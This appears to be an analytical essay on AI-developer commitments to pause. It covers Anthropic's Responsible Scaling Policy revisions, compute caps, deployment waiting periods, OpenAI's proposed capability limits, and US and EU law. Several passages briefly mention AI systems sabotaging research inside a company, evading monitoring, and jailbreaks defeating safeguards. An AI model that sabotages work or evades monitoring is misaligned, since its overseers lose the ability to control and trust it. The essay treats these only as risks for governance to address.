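A company's staff have to keep evaluating models and watching rivals, so it can hardly follow Holton's advice by avoiding the subject. But it could decide in advance what would justify reopening a commitment to pause. On Holton's account, evidence that a test doesn't measure the danger it was meant to would be a good reason, while pressure from a rival's release would be a poor one if the company had expected it. Someone still has to decide which kind of reason the company has, and that person may be under the same pressure.

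Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that resolve is as important as these accounts suggest. They think the self-torturer has to stop at some acceptable point, but not necessarily one he chose in advance. By this reasoning, a developer could move its threshold without being irrational, provided it still stopped in time. But the developer may not know when it has to stop, whereas the self-torturer can try out the settings beforehand.

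Bratman argues in *Rational Planning Agency* that the practical benefits of being a planner don't fully explain why someone should keep to a particular plan. A developer may accept that reliable companies do better on the whole and still ask why it should go through with a planned pause this time.

### Whether a company can be resolute

Resolve seems to require that the agent who carries out the plan is the one who made it. Some philosophers doubt that even one person meets this condition. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, on which a person at different times is no more a single decision-maker than several people are. In a company, the decision-makers at different times are often literally different people. A new chief executive or shareholder did not make the original resolution and may not see why it should restrict them.

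McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, argues that people who live under a constitution can all gain by treating its rules as real constraints, and that they have to settle for a second-best outcome if they treat the rules only as useful advice. A company can be resolute in this way without a single lasting self, provided that enough of the people in charge at each stage accept that the rule settles the question and pass that attitude on along with the rule.

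A charter or policy can pass on the wording of a resolution, but later staff can't easily keep to it if the wording is unclear and they have to guess what was resolved. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said that no version of the Responsible Scaling Policy had made clear what a "commitment" was, or how to read one in a document that everyone expected to be amended. In his account, the authors' intentions and "something-like-case-law" filled the gap.

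A board can outlast the executives who wrote a policy, but it can also approve a new policy, as Anthropic's did in 2026. New owners are another risk. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers and sold the company to Google, which had promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Google didn't keep the promise.

Keeping the same staff may not be enough either. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, joined Anthropic after it had adopted the original policy, but Habryka thinks that employees who drafted the original almost certainly helped change it. Respect for a commitment can also survive in a company's culture even when the company doesn't keep the commitment. Thomas, who supports the new version, wrote of feeling "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first one.

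Publishing the reasons for a policy seems to have made staff somewhat less willing to weaken it. When Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. Karnofsky recalls that when staff later discussed changing a safeguard, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He says this discouraged, but did not rule out, changes that would increase risk. The incentive is partly external, since staff may simply have wanted to avoid embarrassment. But written reasons also help new staff judge whether circumstances have changed enough to justify reconsidering the policy, which they can't do from the rule alone.

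### A resolution or a promise

If a developer promises other people that it will pause, they may have a claim on it even after the plan has stopped making sense for the company. A private resolution to pause gives no one such a claim. Gauthier separates what is rational from what is owed to others, noting that his essay "is about rationality, not morality". By his test, someone can rationally abandon an assurance that has become a bad bargain for them, but that doesn't settle what they owe to a person who gave up a job because of it.

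The dispute over Anthropic's policy is mostly about what the company had led people to expect. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. He says employees also told him at various events that they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, said the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to stricter ones.

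When a critic complained that Anthropic's original policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear. He quoted the policy's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety procedures fell behind. In 2026 he said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, and that Anthropic could still change them. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

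Karnofsky replies that he always expected the policy to change. His other projects had ended up almost unrecognisable from their original pitches, and he says he would never have agreed that only the details of this one could change. His earlier writing on such commitments discussed escape clauses and treated the commitments mainly as a route to regulation. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent, but complains that other employees told him something different. Thomas largely agrees with the complaint. He wrote that much of the first policy's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

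Evidence that people acted on these assurances is harder to find. The commenter aysja wrote that many people had relied on the promise to pause and made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thought such claims probably had some truth but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who had made important plans as a result. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but thought talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. Ruben Bloom recalled that employees had justified working there first by saying Anthropic would not push the frontier, and later by citing the policy.

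Habryka argues that the policy gave employees social licence to work at Anthropic and persuaded people to leave them alone. A critic who decided not to campaign against the company because of the policy would have relied on it as much as someone who took a job there, but would find that reliance harder to prove.

Few of the critics defend resolute choice. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, says essentially nobody is arguing that it should pause purely because it said it would, even if the pause would make no sense. Habryka does want Anthropic to stop scaling, but not because of the policy. On this view, Anthropic can owe people an admission that it broke its word without owing them a pause, and it should expect people to trust it less in future. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly before it had to choose whether to pause.

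The disagreement soon moved to the new policy. Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" to assessing the risks of models it uses internally as well as those it releases. Habryka objected that the company had just disowned most of what makes something a commitment. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" instead, but Mowshowitz thought the right word was "intending".

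## The case for fixed limits and outside enforcement

A developer that can rewrite its own commitments has to resist the temptation to continue scaling each time it reaches a threshold. An outside body with the power to stop the developer could take that decision away from it, as could a fixed limit that applies whatever the latest tests show. Many governments have similarly handed decisions about interest rates to independent central banks.

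### Central banks

A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break that promise once people have agreed on their wages, because unexpected inflation raises employment for a while. People learn to expect this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets higher inflation without the gain in employment. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and not interfering with the banker's decisions.

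A simplified version of Rogoff's model shows how strict the banker should be. Let $\pi$ be inflation, $\pi^e$ the inflation people expected, and $u$ a random shock to the economy that averages zero. Output, compared with its normal level, is

$y = \pi - \pi^e + u$

The public would like output to be 1 above normal and inflation to be zero, so its loss is

$(y - 1)^2 + \pi^2$

The banker sees the shock before acting, and minimises the same loss but multiplies the inflation term by $\lambda$. If people correctly predict what the banker will do on average, inflation is

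$\pi = \dfrac{1}{\lambda} - \dfrac{u}{1+\lambda}$

The first term is wasted inflation, which everyone expects and which therefore creates no jobs. The second is useful, because it offsets part of the shock. A stricter banker, with a higher $\lambda$, reduces both. The public's average loss depends on how large the shocks are:

| Banker's weight on inflation, $\lambda$ | Loss with mild shocks (variance 1) | Loss with severe shocks (variance 4) |
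|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the public) | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 3.61 |
| Cares only about inflation | 2.00 | 5.00 |

Rogoff proved that the best central banker is stricter about inflation than the public but still cares about output. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator should be more cautious than the developers it oversees. But if circumstances vary a lot, a regulator that never approved anything could be worse than having no regulator.

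The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with more independent banks did not have visibly lower growth or higher unemployment.

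Other economists doubted that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation tended to get both independent central banks and low inflation. *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (Campillo and Miron, 1997) found that independence explained little after accounting for other differences, such as openness to trade. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2008) found that in countries that made their central banks more independent, inflation fell mainly where the checks on politicians were of middling strength. Countries with strong checks had less to fix, and politicians could ignore the new law if checks were weak. An AI regulator could similarly have little effect despite full legal independence.

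Central bankers also have an easier task than an AI regulator would. They get new inflation figures every month and can correct most mistakes later. Nobody has a comparable measure of the risk from an AI model.

### Stopping only when a safety case fails

One way to delegate the decision is to make developers convince an outside auditor that each model is safe. If the auditor isn't convinced, the developer has to halt development until it has dealt with the auditor's concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on this approach. The essay comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants companies to slow down.

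Westover's first objection is that developers start the process of stopping too late. Suppose that a model becomes too dangerous when its capability reaches 100 on some scale, and that a developer needs five months to test its models, settle the argument with the auditor and stop. If capability grows by 5% a month, the developer has to start this process at 78. If AI has begun to speed up research and the growth rate is 15%, it has to start at 50. A developer that expected 5% growth and started at 78, but faced 15% growth, would be at about 157 by the time it stopped.

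A buffer like the one Karnofsky proposed would help only if it allowed for this acceleration and covered dangers that arise before release. For example, a thief could steal the method for building a model before the company has built it, when the auditor has no safety case to reject.

The second objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", and thinks auditors might favour some companies over others. Karnofsky also thinks the evidence about risk will stay inconclusive for a long time, but he takes this as a reason to give developers more freedom.

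The auditors' access is another weak point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more inside information than most outsiders get. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know evidence is missing, but they can't check the conclusions against it.

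Westover's last main objection is that people find it hard to believe a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous. By slowing down now, a company shows that it is serious and gives governments time to negotiate before an emergency. But a developer that never meant to pause also gains from being believed, so it might accept a short slowdown to earn a good reputation. Slowing down distinguishes the sincere developer only if that developer loses less by it, which is plausible, since a developer that worries about the danger benefits from the extra time.

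Westover accepts that, ideally, a competent organisation would decide at every moment how much AI research was safe, but people could not agree on such an organisation or write it into law. The argument for fixed limits is therefore that they are the best available substitute for good judgement, much as Kydland and Prescott argued for simple rules in economic policy.

### Caps and waiting periods

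Some limits apply whether or not anyone has found a particular model dangerous. Lifland (2026) calls this unconditional pacing in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and gives the example of a fixed cap on the share of a company's computing power that may go into AI research and development.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how such a cap could work. In its illustration, a company uses 66% of its computing power to make its models more capable. Under a cap it might use 20%, and use more for serving customers and safety research. The company would log every job its chips run, classify each one and publish the totals in a report, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The report would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities,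 because the easiest way to cheat would be to mislabel research. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could evade this basic version, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

A cap on the share of computing power that a company uses for research loosens as its total computing power grows. If a company cuts research from 66% of its computing power to 15% but its total doubles every year, research will be back to its original amount of computing power in a little over two years. Westover mentions a cap of 10% of late-2026 spending, which would not loosen in this way. But even a fixed amount of computing power achieves more as researchers find better methods. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that such progress is harder to monitor than chips are, and that it makes any computing power that escapes the rules increasingly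 potent.

A waiting period restricts what a developer may do with a finished model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposal for an initial 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend this period substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without people taking part or understanding what it does. It would also give staff time to examine a model before it influences the next one.

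Although a waiting period looks easier to check than a cap, an inspector has to know both how old a model is and that no hidden chips are running the new one. Lifland therefore thinks that nearly every kind of limit needs audited records of computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power and reports how much of its research is done by AI.

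elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps but would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while much of the benefit of a waiting period comes later, when AI is doing more of the work.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had set out a wider range of options in August. The simplest was a temporary ban on making the best models more capable. Another would require companies to use, say, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. A third was a waiting period of about nine months. The most ambitious would limit risk itself, for example to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and outside assessors would enforce the limit.

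Lifland and colleagues thought the risk limit would be best if governments could run it well. But the limit depends on a kind of risk assessment that Westover says does not exist yet. It also lets risk accumulate, since a company that took just under 1% risk every month would reach about 11% in a year.

### The limits OpenAI proposed

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits together and pass each one only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

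*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, and that later limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits at all. That is too harsh on a shared threshold, which would help with the problem of rivals. But developers that can agree to raise a limit can also keep raising it together.

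OpenAI's suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $N$ places in a text, its average loss and its perplexity are

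$L = -\dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower figure is better, so a limit would be a level that developers agree not to go below. (Models really predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but said a limit based on it would have three drawbacks.

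*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. In the report's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

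Kaplan's second point was that a company could change its training so that its loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. His third was that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports from Kaplan's reply that developers could use the time spent at the limit to find better training methods.

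Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additional measures would make the limit harder to get around, but they would also bring back some of the discretion that a fixed limit removes, because somebody would have to decide what to do when one measure passed its limit and the others did not.

### How much time the limits would buy

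Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how far several of these limits would delay dangerous AI. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a shorter post also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a rough figure for the cap, and Lifland gives modelled figures for the other measures:

| Limit | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |
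| 60 to 90 day wait before using a new model for AI research | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two points |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

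An intelligence explosion here means very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI. The figures for the waiting periods and the pretraining delay are medians, and Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain. Lifland also calls it generous to assume that the longer wait would cover every small improvement, since Amodei proposed that wait only for models with significantly greater capabilities.

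The waiting periods delay the automation of AI research by roughly their own length, because researchers are always working with models a few weeks or months behind the newest ones. They delay the automation of other white-collar work by about twice as long, because the slower AI researchers then take longer to build the next systems.

Delaying a pretraining run for six weeks does much less because the company's researchers keep working, and the run can use whatever they discover in the meantime. Lifland calls this unused progress a "software overhang", and warns that it could cause a sudden jump in capability or that another country could steal it. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of a 3-day delay is slightly too low, but even a few times that would be far short of six weeks. Anthropic announced both the 14-day wait and the six-week delay for itself in November 2026.

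The people who made these estimates want AI development to slow down, but not every way of doing so looks good in their figures. They also don't think a year would be enough. Larsen and Dean would use that year to negotiate something more durable, and Lifland expects that making the risks very small would take many years. Someone who thinks companies are close to solving the main safety problems would find a year much more valuable.

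### Duties to publish and duties to pause

The law does not yet impose any of these caps or waiting periods. It mostly requires developers to have a plan, which does not by itself require them to stop.

California has considered both. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which has no such ban. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid making false statements about the risks.

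Under Senate Bill 53, a company breaks the law if it promises to pause and then secretly continues, but not if it first rewrites the promise and publishes its reasons. The law therefore helps outsiders believe a company's current commitments, but gives them little assurance that those commitments will still be in place when a model reaches the threshold.

The penalties are also small: California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, which is more than two million times the maximum penalty. Investors and customers might punish a company caught lying far more severely than the fine would. Dean and Larsen suggest first putting reports on computing power in these frameworks, then moving them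 as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures.

The European Union comes closer to a duty to pause. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept, and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The developer still chooses the criteria and makes the first judgement, but the European Commission can challenge that judgement.

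Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. A fine that large could outweigh the gain from continuing. But an order to withdraw a model applies only to the European market, so it would not by itself stop a developer in California from training the next one.

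The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the accord recommends internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Several of the companies had already adopted some of these measures. An auditor and a committee could make it harder for executives to ignore bad news, but the accord sets no level of risk at which anyone has to stop.

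Amodei's proposed legislation would go further than any of these. It would let the government block releases, and even training or internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland expects many disputed judgements but still supports this as better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that followed all the rules could still have to pay damages, which would give it a reason to be careful in situations the legislators had not foreseen.

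### When the limit is wrong

A fixed limit still binds a developer who is tempted to exceed it, but it also stays in force if it was badly designed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many planned laws assumed companies would make progress by pretraining ever larger models, just as companies were turning to other methods. Kaplan's figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 show how badly a limit on pretraining alone could have failed. Senate Bill 53 partly avoids this problem because it counts the computation used in later training as well as in pretraining.

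Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, favours being able to slow AI down but thinks companies could game limits on their resources fairly easily. He would combine resource limits in sequence with safety standards that models must meet and direct limits on the speed of progress. He also expects politicians to act when AI progress frightens them. If nobody has designed a good rule by then, they may simply shut down a company or ban new models. Rejecting an imperfect cap could therefore lead to a worse rule written in a hurry.

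Waiting for a better rule and adopting a crude one both have drawbacks. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, worries that a badly judged slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He strongly supports building the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger appears. This would preserve the option value of waiting, but people would still have to decide when to slow down.

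### Rivals abroad

American limits would not bind Chinese developers. The 15% cap would delay American developers by about a year, and Westover estimates the US lead over China at several months, so the cap would use up that lead unless China slowed down too. Lifland and colleagues think China would slow down, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, and slower American progress would leave them less to copy. How much China slowed would depend on how much of its progress comes from copying, which is hard to measure from outside.

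Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that computing power is a more important advantage than the lead in research. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The US could therefore slow its research and still match China's.

A severe cap would remove much of this advantage. Cutting research from 66% to 15% of a company's computing power reduces it by a factor of 4.4. A Chinese rival with less than a third of the capped American company's computing power would have somewhat more for research if it kept using 66%. The US as a whole would still lead China by about two to one, but only if its companies' separate efforts could be combined. Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its computing power while American companies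 could not.

Parrack also doubts that moving at full speed saves time. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of this delay. An agreement with China would deal with the problem of rivals more directly, but Carlsmith fears that international institutions strong enough to approve or forbid each new step could concentrate power and bring AI development under centralised control.

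### Legislators can change their minds too

In Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, a government broke its word. A legislature could likewise cap AI research while the costs seemed distant, then lift the cap when investors, workers and pension funds began to lose money.

The economist Bennett McCallum raised a similar objection to Rogoff's proposal in the 1990s. A government that can appoint a strict central banker can usually replace one, so delegation moves the temptation to a different office. Supporters can answer that delegation still helps because dismissing a banker or repealing a law takes time and attracts attention, whereas a company can rewrite its framework with a board vote.

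AI rules have already proved easy to undo. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their most powerful training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply in August 2026. Also in 2025, some US politicians tried to block state regulation of AI without passing federal rules to replace it. Amodei wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas. That would also prevent a single repeal in Washington from removing every limit.

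New information or a different view of the costs could have justified either change of course, so neither proves that legislators gave in to temptation. But both give developers a reason to doubt that a limit will last. A developer that expects Congress to lift a cap in a year can keep building data centres and hold back its best ideas for large training runs until then. Soon after the repeal, it would make up part of the year's delay by using the data centres and ideas it had saved up.

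## What Anthropic did as its thresholds came near

Anthropic has the longest record of any developer with a safety framework. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, had revised it eight times by July 2026, and includes a log of the changes in the policy. Anyone can compare what the company promised when a capability threshold was distant with what it did as the threshold came near.

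### The original promises

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It set out ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need. To cover the gap, the company promised to pause scaling or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind, and to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

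Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and kept the main promise, which Anthropic describes in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But it loosened many of the other rules. Anthropic now had to test its models thoroughly every six months instead of every three, and no longer had to keep a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up between its current models and a threshold. The new version also replaced lists of required safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. A model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would no longer trigger ASL-3 automatically, but would only lead to a closer look and faster preparation.

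Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research and began writing reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This gave staff more discretion but put the burden of proof on the company, since inconclusive results would count against the model.

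Anthropic's reasons were mostly practical. Testing every three months had left teams too little time to improve the tests, and nobody knew enough about testing to say how large the buffer should be. Anthropic had also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the sixfold buffer.

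The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking. It responded to the late tests and the missing buffer partly by relaxing the rules it had broken. The company was candid in publishing the lapses, and a three-day delay hardly matters by itself. But a ratchet could begin this way, with the company changing a standard to match what it had already done.

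### Spring 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 31 March 2025. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

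In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It explained that thresholds don't naturally come in levels, so the promise added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. This requires less foresight, because the company can wait until one dangerous model is ready before it thinks about the next. On its public updates page, Anthropic called the changes minor and mentioned the new promise but not the dropped one. It recorded the removal in the policy's changelog.

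Anthropic would have had to keep the old promise within weeks, because it released its first model under ASL-3 in May 2025. By then it had partly defined the next level by naming some abilities that would require more than ASL-3. But in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as largely undefined.

On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic changed a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security rules had to stop from stealing a model's weights. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly the most capable employees working under a foreign state's control. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, on 22 May, the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for it.

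Anthropic may have needed the footnote to release the model without breaking its own policy. Some staff had read the security rules as requiring protection against theft by skilled employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. If those staff were right about the old wording, the company would have had to provide that protection or hold the model back.

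Anthropic argued that insiders mattered little for the dangers that ASL-3 addressed. It expected biological misuse to come from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to lead to this than theft was, and that few employees could steal the weights. In AI research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which generally doesn't require theft.

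The argument about misuse doesn't account for an employee who steals the weights and publishes them, which could give large numbers of people the model without safeguards. Anthropic also cited no new evidence for the change, so it could have made the change much earlier. However, a company may discover what a rule requires only when it tries to comply.

### What ASL-3 made the company do

ASL-3 did change what Anthropic built. In October 2024, seven months before activating the safeguards, the company published a plan for four layers of protection against misuse. It would vet users before giving them access to a model with fewer restrictions, filter questions and answers in real time, monitor conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and quickly patch newly discovered jailbreaks. Anthropic later wrote that it had developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with ASL-3. This fits Karnofsky's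 recollection that many departments put work on jailbreaks ahead of other priorities because of the policy.

The threshold also took effect without proof that a model had crossed it, because Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. The original approach used fixed tests, so staff could have argued that an ambiguous result wasn't a failure, but Version 2.0 had made that argument harder.

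This is good evidence that a written threshold can make a developer work on safeguards when it might have worked on something else. It is weaker evidence that the developer would have paused, because Anthropic never had to choose openly between its promise and its schedule. Its safeguards were ready when it released the model, at what it later called a reasonable cost, and it had just narrowed the security standard.

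### What replaced the promise to pause

The next threshold, AI R&D-4, was harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it, but wrote that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had reached the threshold, the company would have had to make a positive case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, and so did much of the work the threshold called for without declaring that the model had crossed it.

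Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no general promise to pause. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists the steps it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, the steps it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that the danger is under control, but says that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

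Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans differ most at the threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. It recommends that developers be able to show that their models would give little help in causing a catastrophe, even to malicious employees with the fullest access, up to the chief executive. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at breaking its own safeguards. These are mostly promises to do work, so Anthropic could keep them all without making its models safe enough to meet its recommendation.

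Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, its term for one that reaches this same threshold. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead but can't yet make the strong argument for safety, and the promise lasts only as long as the lead. In the second, all the rivals at that level can make the argument and Anthropic can't match their safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay if the race is close and some rivals can't make the argument.

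Otherwise, Anthropic weighs risks against benefits. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their argument relies heavily on the danger that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Inadequate safeguards were a reason to stop under the old policy, but Anthropic can now describe the risk as high and still continue if it explains why and the required people approve.

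Anthropic gave much the same reasons as Karnofsky, including that the evidence about risk was ambiguous and that no company could build some of the safeguards alone. It had hoped that governments would help by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but governments had moved slowly. The company considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to comply with, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It preferred to admit the problem before reaching those levels.

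Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member as saying that the new system allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Habryka recalls that employees used the same image of Ulysses to reassure him about the old policy.

Some parts of version 3.0 are stricter. Anthropic has to report on models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It also has to acknowledge when its models are dangerous in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from other developers' models.

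But the rewrite also removed AI R&D-4, the threshold Anthropic had just found hard to rule out. The closest replacement covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic promises to report on that risk and expects to be able to argue that it is low, but gives no guarantee.

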